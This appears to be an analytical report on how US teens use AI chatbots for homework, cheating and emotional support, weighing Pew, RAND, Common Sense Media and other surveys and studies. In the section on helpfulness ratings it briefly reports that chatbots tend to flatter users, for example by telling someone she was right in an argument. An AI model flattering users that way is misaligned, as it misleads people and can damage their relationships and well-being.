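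The tutor version therefore prevented the loss seen with plain GPT-4, but left students no better off than if they had practised without AI. Common Sense Media's August report cites this experiment as showing that AI designed for tutoring led to "higher grades and more retention". That is true only in comparison with plain GPT-4.

Students with either version of the chatbot got far more of their practice work right, so if asked Pew's question, they would have had good reason to call it "extremely helpful" for completing schoolwork. Yet judging by the exam, one group learned less than the students without AI, and the other learned about the same.

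The experiment is a limited guide to American homework because it covered one subject, and its students used the AI in organised practice sessions instead of choosing when to open it at home. It also used GPT-4, which is far behind today's models. Newer models give more reliable explanations, but their answers are also more reliable, so students have less reason to check them.

### Homework in China

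A much larger study, *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026), analysed 30 months of records for 26,811 Chinese students in grades 7 to 12 who chose for themselves whether to use AI. After students started using AI, their homework scores rose by 18% and the time they spent on homework fell by 30%. Within six months, their scores on monthly closed-book exams were 20% lower. Scores on the high-stakes entrance exams fell by 18% for high school and 24% for college, and the full loss took about two years to appear.

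Students began using AI at different times rather than being assigned to it at random, so Strömberg and colleagues compared how each adopter's scores changed with how other students' scores changed over the same months. Each student's earlier scores serve as a baseline, which accounts for the fact that weaker students may use AI more. The comparison could still mislead if a student lost interest in school, started using AI to get through the homework, and would have done worse in the exams anyway. The study also relied on students' own reports of when they used AI, as The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost* explains. The losses are so large that an independent replication would be valuable.

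Strömberg and colleagues found that losses among AI users fell mainly on the about 80% who finished their homework exceptionally fast and got high marks for it, as students would if they were copying. AI users who spent about as long on homework as non-users lost little. Pew asked how much schoolwork teens do with chatbots but has published nothing about how long the work takes them, which might better indicate whether they are learning.

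*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from American data. The researchers studied millions of interactions on a commercial math platform over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release. They had no randomly assigned groups either, so they compared problems that are more and less susceptible to AI use, and supervised work with unsupervised work. Students spent less time on problems and learned less. The paper also describes three randomised experiments by other researchers, in which AI help improved people's performance in math and reading but left them less persistent and less successful once they had to work alone.

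### Trials that found gains

AI can also help students learn. In a Nigerian trial summarised in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, researchers randomly assigned 759 secondary school students to practise English with a chatbot or to a control group without AI. The chatbot group scored 0.24 standard deviations higher on a later English test without AI and 0.21 higher on the school's regular end-of-term exam. Gains of this size would move an average student ahead of roughly 58% or 59% of the control group.

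This is encouraging because the gain appeared in an ordinary school exam as well as in the researchers' own test. Part of the gain could come from extra practice, if the control group spent less time on English. Chatbots may also suit language learning unusually well, since students practise English by writing to one in English but don't practise solving equations by reading its solutions.

Two British trials tested AI tutors designed for schools. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports one of them, which involved 165 students at five secondary schools. Some students chatted about math with human tutors. Others got help from LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching, which drafted questions and explanations in the chats. Students with LearnLM's help solved 66.2% of new problems on later topics, compared with 60.7% for those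 who had human tutors alone. The trial was small, and Google was testing its own model. But a human tutor is a high standard to match, and most teens doing homework at night don't have one.

The other British trial compared an AI tutoring platform with students' usual revision for the GCSE science exams, which students in England take at about 16. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) found that students who used the platform did better on long written answers in physics, chemistry and biology. The evidence is weaker than for the Nigerian trial because some students dropped out, the follow-up was short, participating teachers entered the test data, and Medly, the company behind the platform, paid for the evaluation. The paper calls for replication before anyone claims that the platform works.

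In Common Sense Media's August survey, only 14% of teens who use AI for schoolwork, or about 10% of all US teens, use an AI tutor such as Khanmigo. Teens can ask an ordinary chatbot such as ChatGPT for a hint instead of an answer, and many evidently do, but they don't have to.

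## How common teens think cheating with chatbots is

Pew asked 1,256 teens how often, as far as they knew, students at their school used AI chatbots "to cheat on their schoolwork." These teens had all heard of chatbots, and none were homeschooled. The topline in McClain and colleagues gives the answers on both bases.

| How often | All teens | Teens whom Pew asked |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely often | 13% | 15% |
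| Very often | 21% | 24% |
| Somewhat often | 25% | 28% |
| Rarely | 10% | 12% |
| Never | 3% | 4% |
| Not sure | 15% | 17% |
| Not asked | 12% | – |

Of all teens, 34% said cheating with chatbots happens extremely or very often and 25% said somewhat often, for a total of 59% in Pew's report. Another 14% said rarely or never (the separate rows add up to 13% because of rounding), and 15% were not sure. The remaining 12% had not heard of chatbots or were homeschooled. Excluding them raises the 59% to 67%.

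McClain and colleagues also describe the 59% as teens who think this cheating happens "at least sometimes", but "sometimes" was not one of the answers. Teens who thought classmates cheated with chatbots now and then had to choose between "somewhat often" and "rarely", so some of the 25% who chose "somewhat often" may have had fairly infrequent cheating in mind.

### A belief about other students

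Pew asked teens how often cheating happens at their school, which is different from how many students do it. If 20 students at a school of 1,000 often handed in work written by ChatGPT and everyone knew it, all 1,000 could truthfully answer "often", although only 2% cheated. The answers could also understate cheating. If 500 students cheated with chatbots but kept it secret, many of their classmates would say "rarely" or "not sure".

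The 59% therefore doesn't measure how many teens cheat, and Pew has published no question about the respondents' own cheating. Small's headline that 60% of teens call AI cheating "normal" doesn't match Pew's question, since a teen can think cheating happens often without considering it normal.

Education Next's *From Crib Sheets to AI Cheats, Everyone’s Doing It* illustrates what teens may mean when they answer "extremely often". Two brothers in high school say that most students now cheat most of the time. They describe classmates who send each other photos of homework on Snapchat, have ChatGPT write essays, and type test questions into Google. Only the essays clearly involve a chatbot. The brothers are well placed to notice cheating, but they could easily overlook students who quietly do their own work.

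### Why teens who use chatbots for schoolwork report more cheating

Among teens who have used chatbots for schoolwork, 76% think students at their school use them to cheat at least somewhat often. McClain and colleagues don't give the figure for the other 46% of teens, but it must be about 39% for the figure among all teens to be 59% (54% × 76% + 46% × 39%).

Part of this gap exists because the second group includes all the teens who had never heard of chatbots, whom Pew didn't ask. Among those in the group whom Pew did ask, the share is probably around half, though the exact figure depends on how many homeschooled teens use chatbots for schoolwork. That still leaves a gap of 20 points or more, which is too large to be due to chance.

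Teens who use chatbots for schoolwork may know more about how common cheating is. They can recognise a chatbot's style in a classmate's essay, and friends may be more willing to tell them about cheating with chatbots because they use chatbots too. Non-users would then be less sure how much cheating happens, and their estimates would be too low.

Chatbot users may instead be projecting. People tend to assume that others behave as they do, so a teen who copies answers from ChatGPT may think most classmates do too. In that case, the users' estimates would be too high.

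The two groups may also attend different schools. At schools where chatbots are common, more teens use them for legitimate help and more use them to cheat, so both groups could be describing their own schools accurately.

Victor Lee, an education researcher at Stanford, wrote in an essay for Vox that students who think everyone around them is cheating tend to find some kinds of cheating more acceptable. Some teens may have started using chatbots for schoolwork because they thought their classmates already did.

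Researchers could test these explanations by surveying many students at each school. If the gap comes from differences between schools, it should disappear when researchers compare users and non-users at the same school. If it comes from projection, teens who cheat should report more cheating than classmates who use chatbots as much but don't cheat. Pew interviewed one teen per household across the country and has published nothing about the teens' own cheating, so its figures can't show which explanation is right.

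### What counts as cheating

Pew did not define "cheat", and many common uses of chatbots are hard to classify:

- **Editing one's own essay.** Few teachers would object if a chatbot corrected a student's commas. If it rewrites every paragraph, the ideas may still be the student's, but the writing no longer is.
- **Checking a math answer.** This resembles looking in the back of the textbook. But a student who finds a mistake and copies the chatbot's solution has handed in work that is not her own.
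- **Summarizing an assigned novel.** A student can read the summary to review the plot or to avoid reading the book. He may hand in nothing that a chatbot wrote, yet in the second case he has skipped the assignment.

Students disagree about what counts as cheating with AI, even in what seems to be the clearest case. In RAND's December 2025 survey, only 45% said that getting direct answers to homework from AI is cheating, according to eSchool News (2026). Nearly 80% said that using AI to understand an assignment is not cheating, and 72% said the same about brainstorming. Half said it depends when AI is used for writing. Two teens who see the same classmate copy answers from ChatGPT could therefore give Pew opposite responses.

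Denise Pope, who works with Lee at Stanford, said in a 2023 interview with the Stanford Graduate School of Education that schools had never treated help from a parent or tutor as cheating. Students in her focus groups wondered why they couldn't use ChatGPT the same way, as long as it didn't write the whole paper.

Adults also find it hard to tell when using a chatbot is cheating. Michael Robb of Common Sense Media told Education Week (2026) about watching his teenage son work on a math problem with ChatGPT, which broke the problem into steps but may also have been spoon-feeding him. Robb suspects that teens make up their own rules where schools have none, so they may not think they are cheating when others would say they are.

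### What students say about their own cheating

Lee and Pope have used anonymous surveys to study students' own cheating. They ask about specific acts, such as copying homework, because students can disagree about what counts as cheating but usually know whether they have copied. They accept that some students probably still underreport these acts.

Cheating was common long before chatbots. Research from before ChatGPT found that more than 80% of high school students cheated in some way, according to the education magazine Kappan. Rates from different surveys are hard to compare because they depend on how many kinds of cheating each survey lists and the period it covers.

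In *Cheating in the age of generative AI* (2024), Lee, Pope and colleagues compared data from the same three high schools before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and found that cheating stayed relatively stable. In surveys from fall 2023, 60% to 70% of high school students reported cheating, about the same as before ChatGPT, according to Piedmont Exedra's *High school cheating increase from ChatGPT?* (2024). But that was very early, when Pew found that only 13% of all teens had used ChatGPT for schoolwork. Even if all of them had cheated with it, the total might barely have changed.

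The follow-up, *Cheating in the second year of generative AI chatbots*, covered 4,354 students at six high schools and again found that AI had not changed the patterns of cheating. The study appeared in February 2026, but it describes students about a year and a half after ChatGPT's release, well before Pew's survey.

Challenge Success, a nonprofit that Pope co-founded, has published more recent figures. Its *When AI Replaces the Friend Who “Helped” With Chemistry Homework* (2026) compares high school students' answers from three periods: 13,524 students in the first half of 2024, 22,460 in the following school year, and 6,499 in fall 2025, when Pew was also interviewing. Most kinds of cheating remained stable. Students reported slightly more use of chatbots as an "unauthorized aid", somewhat less copying of homework, and less working together when a teacher had told them to work alone.

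This pattern could explain why teens see so much cheating with AI while surveys find little change in cheating overall. A student who once copied a friend's chemistry homework may now ask ChatGPT. Challenge Success raises this possibility but did not follow individual students, and the mix of schools may have changed between survey rounds. Students may also interpret "unauthorized" differently, because a student whose school has no rules on AI may not consider any use unauthorized.

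Far fewer students admit to having AI do whole assignments. In the three-school study, 11% had used AI to write papers, according to a summary of Lee's essay by the news site 112.ua. In samples of 28,000 to 39,000 students in 2024 and 2025, 15% had used it to create their work. The two figures come from different groups, so they don't establish an increase. At a school of 1,000, 15% would be 150 students, easily enough for most classmates to say cheating happens often.

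### Reasons to doubt the self-reports

Students may hide cheating even in an anonymous survey, so some researchers ask about it indirectly. In a list experiment, for example, students say how many statements on a list are true of them, but not which ones. A randomly chosen half get a list with one extra statement about cheating with AI, and the difference between the two groups' averages gives the share who have done it. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* cites studies that used methods designed to reduce such dishonesty and found that 20% to 34% of college students had cheated with AI.

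The same paper describes a study in which researchers looked for signs of AI use in the coursework of 70 undergraduates. More than half of the students whose work showed clear signs denied using AI. If high school students are equally reluctant to admit using it, the 15% figure could be much too low.

Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues' data from a math platform also suggest a larger change than the surveys do. In the almost three years after ChatGPT's release, the time high school students spent on word problems, which they can paste into a chatbot, fell by 31% relative to the time they spent on problems that require adjusting a graph on the screen. The relative drop was 9% in middle school, with no detectable change in fifth grade. In a separate college placement test, students also sped up on word problems, but only when nobody supervised them.

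The researchers did not observe AI use directly, and some teachers may have allowed it for practice problems. The 31% is a drop in time rather than a share of students, so it can't be compared with the 15%. Still, the drop suggests that many high school students work differently when they can use a chatbot, whether or not they would call that cheating.

### How far schools can rely on AI detectors

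When researchers run training sessions for schools, someone always asks whether there is a good AI detector, according to Kappan. These programs estimate whether a chatbot wrote a text. In the 2023 interview, Lee and Pope called them highly unreliable. Both chatbots and detectors have changed since then, so schools can't use that assessment to judge how accurate a current product is. A July article in Fortune (2026) suggests that teachers may still wonder whether a piece of work reflects the student's thinking or a chatbot's.

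Even a fairly accurate detector would flag some honest students' essays. Suppose a chatbot wrote 150 of 1,000 essays, and a detector flags 80% of those and 2% of the rest. It would flag 120 essays correctly and 17 wrongly, so about one in eight accused students would be innocent. If a chatbot wrote only 50 of the essays, the detector would flag 40 correctly and 19 wrongly, and about a third of the accused students would be innocent.

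The risk also grows with every assignment. At the same 2% error rate, a student who honestly writes 30 essays a year would have a 45% chance of at least one false flag, if the errors were independent. eSchool News (2026) reported in January that half of students in a 2025 RAND survey worried about being falsely accused of cheating with AI.

Text detectors are little use for much of what teens do with chatbots. They can't show whether a student solved an equation or copied the answer, or whether the student read the novel or only a summary. Students can also disguise a chatbot's writing. In the schoolwork survey that NORC conducted for Common Sense Media in April and May 2026, 31% of teens who use AI for schoolwork said they get an answer and rewrite it to sound like them. Even if a detector correctly identifies AI text, the teacher still has to decide whether the student broke a rule.

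### What rules schools have

Many schools have not written such rules down. In spring 2025, 45% of principals told RAND that their school or district had a policy on AI, and 34% of teachers reported one that specifically covered academic integrity. Most principals in a national survey of more than 1,200 reported no written AI policy, according to the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago. Their schools overwhelmingly allowed AI with guidelines instead of banning it.

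Students' accounts are less consistent. In its spring 2026 survey, Common Sense Media asked all teens about their school's rules:

- 33% said they may use AI and understand the rules.
- 23% said their school bans AI.
- 9% said their school doesn't seem to have any rules.
- 35% didn't know or didn't understand the rules.

In RAND's December survey, by contrast, only 9% of middle school students and 7% of high school students said their school permits AI for homework, according to K-12 Dive. One likely reason is that Common Sense Media asked about AI use in general, and a school may allow AI in class but not at home. In Common Sense Media's survey, 28% of teens said rules vary a lot from teacher to teacher, and only 44% said a teacher had ever discussed in class when to use AI and when not to.

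These differences affect the answers to Pew's question. A student who asks ChatGPT to explain photosynthesis is breaking the rules at a school that bans AI, and classmates could reasonably call that cheating, but the same request is ordinary studying at a school that allows explanations. So some teens who told Pew that cheating is frequent may attend schools with strict rules rather than schools where more students copy.

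Bans are also hard to enforce. Among teens who use AI for schoolwork, 44% had found an AI tool blocked on a school network or device, and 59% of those had used a personal device to reach it. That is about 26% of teens who use AI for schoolwork, or 18% of all teens.

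## Emotional support and casual conversation

Pew found that 12% of all teens had used a chatbot for emotional support or advice, and 16% for casual conversation. Among teens who use chatbots, the shares were 18% and 25%. These two uses were the least common of the eight on Pew's list, but they cause much of the public worry about teens and chatbots.

The 12% figure for emotional support corresponds to about 2.6 million teens. In their second RAND survey on chatbots and mental health, McBain and colleagues put the number of Americans aged 12 to 21 at 42.8 million, an average of about 4.3 million for each year of age, or 21.4 million aged 13 to 17. The 12% has a margin of error of about 2.1 percentage points, so the true number is probably between 2.1 and 3.0 million. The same calculation for casual conversation gives 3.4 million, with a range of 2.9 to 3.9 million.

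Pew has not published how many teens had used chatbots for both emotional support and casual conversation, so the share of all teens who had done at least one could be anywhere from 16% to 28%. Adding the two figures gives 28%, which is correct only if no teen had done both.

### What the two items cover

The survey item "Get emotional support or advice" combines comfort with practical help. A girl who asks ChatGPT how to apologise to a friend and a boy who writes to it because he can't stop crying would both say yes.

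Some teens may also have taken "advice" to mean advice of any kind, such as which bike to buy, but few can have done so, because only 18% of chatbot users said yes to Pew. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey in which 68% of young people had asked AI for advice.

Pew didn't ask how often teens sought support, how upset they were, which chatbot they used or whether it helped. "Casual conversation" could also mean either five minutes of joking with ChatGPT or months of daily talk.

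Personal talk appears to make up very little of what people write to ChatGPT. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang et al., 2026) cites an analysis of more than 1.1 million conversations in which only 1.9% of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection. This is compatible with Pew's 18%, which is a share of teens rather than of messages. A teen who sends 500 messages about homework and ten about a breakup has used a chatbot for emotional support, though only about 2% of her messages were personal.

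### RAND's higher figure

The second RAND survey, which appeared in JAMA Pediatrics in June 2026, took place about a month after Pew's. Of its 1,009 respondents aged 12 to 21, 19.2% had used a chatbot for mental health advice. Among these users:

- 42.8% sought such advice at least monthly.
- 91.7% found it somewhat or very helpful.
- 63.3% had told no one about it.

These three percentages come from only about 190 people, so none of them is precise to a tenth of a point. The margin of error on the 63.3% is at least seven points.

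Age probably explains much of the difference between RAND's 19.2% and Pew's 12%. RAND's sample included young adults, and the odds of having sought advice were 3.65 times as high at ages 18 to 21 as at ages 12 to 14. If the odds at ages 15 to 17 were proportionally midway between the two, RAND's overall figure would break down into about 10% of the youngest group, 17% of the middle group and 28% of the oldest. The rate for ages 13 to 17 would then be about 14%, close to Pew's. This estimate is rough because the ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 6.7, and McBain and colleagues adjusted it for other traits. But Pew's surveys show a similar age pattern, with one in five adults under 30 getting emotional support from chatbots.

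The wording could account for the rest, because RAND's question also covered stress. A student who is stressed about exams and asks ChatGPT for a revision plan could say yes to RAND's question, but might not think of the plan as emotional support.

RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) reports rapid growth from 13.1% in a similar survey "a year earlier". But Psychiatric News' *More than one in eight U.S. youth use AI chatbots* dates the first survey to February and March 2025, so the increase took eight or nine months. A six-point rise is unlikely to be due to chance in samples of this size.

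Some of the rise may still come from changes to the survey. The first survey asked about feeling sad, angry or nervous, and the second added "stressed", which is probably the most common of the four among students. RAND also drew respondents from different panels. The first survey used the American Life Panel and KnowledgePanel, which Pew also used, according to PsyPost's *One in eight US adolescents and young adults use AI chatbots*. The second used RAND's American Youth Panel.

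Surveys disagree about whether girls or boys are more likely to use chatbots this way. In RAND's second survey, female respondents had about twice the odds of male respondents, but McClain and colleagues found that boys and girls generally use chatbots for the same kinds of tasks. Digital Wellness Lab's *How Teens in the U.S., Brazil, and France Use AI Chatbots*, based on a survey of nearly 2,850 teens in late 2025, identifies boys in particular as needing support with personal and emotional uses of AI.

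### Surveys with even higher figures

In Common Sense Media's June 2026 survey, about 43% of the teens who use AI had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it. That is about 39% of all teens, more than three times the 12% in Pew's report.

The survey took place five months after Pew's and covered all kinds of AI, but neither difference seems large enough to explain such a gap. The question's format may matter more, because Common Sense Media's answer options included "less than once a month", which makes it easy to report something that happened once or twice. Among AI users aged 9 to 17, 37% had discussed their feelings with AI, and 14% did so less than once a month.

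Without these occasional users, 23% of AI users, or about 20% of all the children surveyed, still discuss their feelings with AI at least monthly. The rest of the gap probably comes from differences in what the two questions describe. A teen who complains to a chatbot about an unfair coach is discussing a personal problem, but he may not think of it as seeking emotional support. Teens may also find it more embarrassing to say they needed support.

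The Jed Foundation's *New JED Research Shows Link Between Teens' AI Use, Suicidal Thoughts* (2026) reports a still higher figure, with more than half of middle and high school students using AI when they feel sad, stressed, lonely or overwhelmed. This may include stressed students who only want help with an assignment, because the question covers what students do when they have these feelings.

JED's sample also does not represent the whole country. According to the Jed Foundation's *JED Releases Preliminary Research on How Teens Are Using Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the students attended 21 schools and school districts enrolled in JED's own programme. Schools may well join because they are worried about their students' mental health. Chatbot use was unusually common in this group, at 90%.

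Gallup, working with the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital, surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 online in 16 countries. Gault reports that 33% had used AI as a companion. That figure is a poor guide to American teens because the sample includes adults, and because young people in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom showed the least interest in AI. Only 20% of them used it daily, compared with almost 40% in Brazil.

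The table gives each result as a share of everyone in the group, including those who don't use AI.

| Survey | Group | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| McClain and colleagues (Pew) | US teens aged 13 to 17 | Ever used a chatbot for emotional support or advice | 12% |
| McBain and colleagues (RAND) | US, aged 12 to 21 | Used a chatbot for advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | 19% |
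| Gault (Gallup) | 16 countries, aged 15 to 22 | Used AI as a companion | 33% |
| Common Sense Media, June | US teens aged 13 to 17 | Discussed feelings or personal problems with AI | About 39% |
| The Jed Foundation | Students in JED's school programme | Use AI when sad, stressed, lonely or overwhelmed | More than half |

Pew asked the narrowest question, so its 12% figure is probably a low estimate of how many teens bring personal matters to a chatbot. None of the five surveys measured how many teens rely on a chatbot in a serious crisis.

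### Access and privacy

Teens can use a chatbot at night, for little or no money, and without confiding in someone who might tell others at school. These advantages matter most to teens who have nobody else to talk to. The Jed Foundation and the research company Surgo Health surveyed more than 1,300 people aged 13 to 24, of whom 12% had used AI for their mental health. (Pew's matching figure of 12% is a coincidence, since the two surveys covered different ages and asked different questions.) Of these users, 65% said they turned to AI because they had no one they trusted to confide in. Young people whose caregivers had not supported them when they asked for help, or who didn't know they could get professional help, were two to three times as likely as others to have used AI for their mental health.

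Some of these young people may get no help at all without a chatbot, so a chatbot could do them some good even if it were much worse than a therapist.

Chatbots also reach people who already have other help. In RAND's second survey, the odds of having asked a chatbot for mental health advice were 1.89 times as high among those who had recently spoken with a physician about their mental health. People who have a doctor may still want to talk between appointments, and people with more serious problems are more likely to seek every kind of help.

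Privacy is a motive among adults too. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026), a Pew report from August, found that 18% of all US adults use chatbots to get health information they are uncomfortable talking about, and 22% use them because they are free or cheap. Pew asked about health in general, so these answers may concern physical or mental health.

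The evidence that chatbots help people is weaker than the evidence that people like them. RAND's 91.7% figure combines "somewhat" and "very" helpful ratings, and the researchers warn that it may reflect chatbots' tendency to flatter users. For example, a person who is told that she was right in an argument with a friend may find this very helpful, even if it makes her less likely to keep the friend.

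The Jed Foundation and Surgo Health asked about experiences over a longer period. The foundation's *Youth Mental Health in the AI Era* reports that short-term relief was common but did not consistently lead to good experiences over time. Neutral or negative experiences were more common among young people who used AI in place of care than among those who used it alongside other support. The first group may have had worse problems to begin with, so this comparison can't show that the chatbot caused the difference.

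Experiments provide better evidence of a short-term benefit. *Do AI companions make loneliness worse?* (Moen, 2026), a research review published by an app maker, describes experiments in which people felt less lonely after briefly using a companion chatbot. The improvement was similar to that from talking with a human. These experiments don't show how using a chatbot every evening for a year affects someone.

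### Flattery, dependence and crises

Critics worry that chatbots agree too readily, keep users coming back and fail those in danger. The lawsuits over teen suicides concern the most serious cases. Surveys are a poor way to study these cases because few respondents have been in such a crisis, and the people chatbots harmed most may be the least likely to answer.

Common Sense Media found that 39% of children who had discussed their feelings or personal problems with AI said a chatbot had given them information about where to get mental health support. Among those who also felt lonely often or sometimes, the figure was 48%.

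The other 61% had never received such information. This figure doesn't show how well chatbots handle a crisis, because many of these teens may have talked about a quarrel or a bad grade, and getting a helpline number after every complaint would be tiresome. Researchers would need to read the conversations to judge whether the chatbots missed signs of danger.

Some children seem attached to chatbots. A quarter of those who had discussed their feelings with AI, or about 8% of all the children in the survey, said it sometimes understands them better than most people do. This could be a sign of dependence, or it could mean that the people around them don't listen very well.

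Few children would turn to AI first for emotional support. Asked whom they would talk to first about their feelings or personal problems, 56% of all the children chose a trusted adult, 32% a friend and 5% a chatbot. About 32% had discussed such things with AI, so more than four in five of this group would still go first to someone else or to no one. The least happy children were the most likely to choose a chatbot. It was the first choice of 16% of those who rated their happiness at 6 or lower out of 10, compared with 2% of those who rated it at 9 or 10.

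Common Sense Media found that 20% of children who use AI, and 42% of those who use it daily, would find it hard to go a month without it. This is weak evidence of emotional dependence, because the question covered all uses of AI, and a student who relies on ChatGPT for math would also find it hard to go without.

### Whether chatbots make teens lonelier

Several surveys have found that young people who turn to AI for personal reasons have lower well-being than those who don't. In JED's research, students who used AI when in distress were more likely to report poor mental health and a history of suicidal thoughts and attempts, according to Chatterjee. In Gallup's study, those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. Times Higher Education's *One in four students turn to AI chatbots for mental health help* (2026) reports University of Bath research that found university students with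 the lowest well-being were more likely to rely on chatbots.

One would expect this pattern even if chatbots had no effect, because people in distress look for support more than people who feel fine. According to Common Sense Media, 45% of children who use AI and feel lonely at least sometimes have discussed their feelings with it, compared with 31% of those who hardly ever or never feel lonely. These figures imply that about 43% of children who use AI are lonely at least sometimes, including about 52% of those who confide in it and 38% of those who don't.

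The first comparison makes it look as though loneliness leads children to confide in AI, and the second makes it look as though confiding in AI causes loneliness. Both describe the same children at the same moment, so they can't show which came first. Loneliness and confiding in AI could also share another cause. For example, a child who has just moved to a new town may be lonely and have plenty of time to talk to ChatGPT.

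Kayla Anderson, who led JED's research, told Chatterjee that the data can't show whether AI contributes to poor mental health or whether students already in distress turn to AI more. Gallup gives the same warning about its results. Anne Maheux, a psychologist at the University of North Carolina who did not work on JED's survey, thinks the link may go both ways. She sees preliminary data as suggesting that children with worse mental health seek out AI, which may then worsen their problems.

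Following the same people over time can show whether chatbot use or loneliness rose first. Moen describes a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults in which people who used social chatbots more tended to become lonelier, and lonelier people tended to use chatbots more. This fits Maheux's view, although the study did not cover teens, and a divorce or a lost job could still lead to both loneliness and chatbot use.

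Only an experiment can rule out such explanations. Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The 14-day group became slightly less lonely than the one-day group, and the difference was still there two weeks after they resumed using AI. The 14-day group also met more people in person and spent more time socialising.

These people mostly did not use ChatGPT for company, and 84.4% used it most often for productivity. Their written answers suggest that they asked other people for help they would normally have sought from AI, and that this brought them into contact with others. A teen who asks ChatGPT about every chemistry problem might lose some of this contact with classmates, even if he never talks to it about his feelings.

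The study is the strongest evidence here that AI use can cause loneliness, but the effect was small. Participants also knew which group they were in, so those who had given up AI for two weeks may have made more of an effort to see people. Because few participants used ChatGPT mainly for emotional reasons, the result can't show whether a lonely teen would be better off without a chatbot to confide in.

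Most people who have used chatbots say their loneliness didn't change. In a May poll of 496 Americans, reported in Verasight's *For many users, AI chatbots don't affect loneliness* (2026), 45% reported no change, 10% said chatbots had made their loneliness better, 5% said worse, and 40% had never used one. But people can't easily tell how lonely they would have been without chatbots. Someone who now asks a chatbot for help instead of colleagues might feel lonelier and never connect the two.

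The evidence is uncertain about how confiding in chatbots affects teens. It is much clearer that teens who do so are more likely than others to be struggling, so adults have good reason to ask teens whether they confide in chatbots, whatever the cause of the link.

### New limits for minors since the survey

OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT on 29 September 2025, four days into Pew's survey. Parents can link their account to their teen's, and OpenAI may alert the parents if it detects signs that the teen is in serious distress.

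On 13 October, four days after the last interview, California's governor signed SB 243, the chatbot bill the State Assembly had passed in September. The law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. If a company knows a user is a minor, it must also remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break.

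Character.AI made the most drastic change. It first limited under-18s to two hours a day of open-ended chat with its characters, then ended these chats for them by 25 November 2025. In January 2026, Meta said it would suspend teens' access to its AI characters while it developed a new version with parental controls.

Pew's 12% therefore describes teens just before most of these limits took effect. The share has not necessarily fallen since, because Pew asked whether teens had *ever* used a chatbot for emotional support. A teen who confided in a Character.ai character in 2024 can still truthfully say yes. New limits can lower the figure only gradually, as older teens leave the age group and younger ones who never had the same access enter it.

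In Pew's survey, 9% of teens used Character.ai, but only 5% used chatbots and not ChatGPT, so at least four in nine Character.ai users must also have used ChatGPT. Given the growth in RAND's surveys, Pew's 12% figure for emotional support is more likely to be too low than too high for the end of 2026. The mix of products has probably shifted from companion apps towards general assistants.

### What adults think of such use

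For its August 2026 report, Pew also asked 3,488 US adults whether chatbots do more to help or hurt people who use them for support with loneliness, depression or stress. The survey ran from 22 to 28 June and has a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points. The table gives figures from *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) and omits adults who said chatbots neither help nor hurt.

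| Support with | Group | More hurt | More help | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | All adults | 39% | 19% | 27% |
| Loneliness | Ages 18 to 29 | 49% | 23% | 15% |
| Depression | All adults | 36% | 17% | 33% |
| Depression | Ages 18 to 29 | 41% | 23% | 20% |
| Stress | All adults | 29% | 22% | 31% |
| Stress | Ages 18 to 29 | 32% | 30% | 21% |

About twice as many adults think chatbots do more to hurt people who are lonely or depressed as think they do more to help. Opinion is more evenly divided on stress, perhaps because people imagine a chatbot helping with a schedule or a breathing exercise. Many adults are unsure, especially those aged 65 and older, at least 40% of whom were unsure about each of the three problems.

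Adults under 30 are more likely than older adults to use chatbots for emotional support, yet about half of adults under 30 think chatbots do more to hurt lonely people than to help them. Both findings can hold because about one in five adults under 30 use chatbots this way and 23% think chatbots do more to help with loneliness, so the two groups could largely be the same people. Some users may also think that a chatbot is fine for them but bad for others.

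People who use chatbots for health information are much more positive about their own experience. In the same survey, 47% of them found the information extremely or very helpful and 48% found it somewhat helpful, which is almost the same total as in RAND's survey of young people. But adults who are more excited than concerned about AI are more likely to use chatbots for health in the first place (60%, compared with 21% of those who are more concerned).

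These opinions aren't evidence of how chatbots affect people, and Pew's question didn't mention teens. An adult who thinks a chatbot can ease a colleague's stress might still object to a 13-year-old confiding in one.

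## What parents know and what they accept

Just over half of parents told Pew that their teen uses chatbots. Pew asked the 1,401 parents who had heard of chatbots whether, as far as they knew, their teen ever used one, and gave the same three examples as in the teens' question. The topline in McClain and colleagues gives the answers as percentages of all parents and of those who had heard of chatbots.

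| Answer | All parents | Parents who had heard of chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, they do | 51% | 53% |
| No, they do not | 18% | 18% |
| Not sure | 28% | 29% |
| Had not heard of chatbots | 4% | – |

Sixty-four percent of teens said they use chatbots, 13 percentage points more than the share of parents who said their teen does. The margin of error for that difference is about 4.7 points (√(3.3² + 3.3²)), so chance does not explain it.

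Many parents know what ChatGPT is but don't know whether their own child uses it. A lack of familiarity with chatbots doesn't explain this, since 55% of all parents had heard a lot about them and 41% had heard a little, almost the same as among teens (56% and 39%).

### How much of the gap is uncertainty

Most of the 49% of parents who didn't say their teen uses chatbots were unsure or had never heard of them. Only 18% of all parents said their teen doesn't use chatbots, and all of them could be right, since 36% of teens don't. The figures therefore don't support the education newsletter ClassCloud's reading that about half of parents have "a working assumption that's wrong".

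Monica Anderson, a co-author of the Pew report, drew attention to the unsure parents in an interview with Fortune (2026). Fortune also says that some teens are "shielding" their AI use from their parents, or at least using AI without their parents' knowledge. Pew's figures support only the second claim, because Pew published no question about whether teens hide their use.

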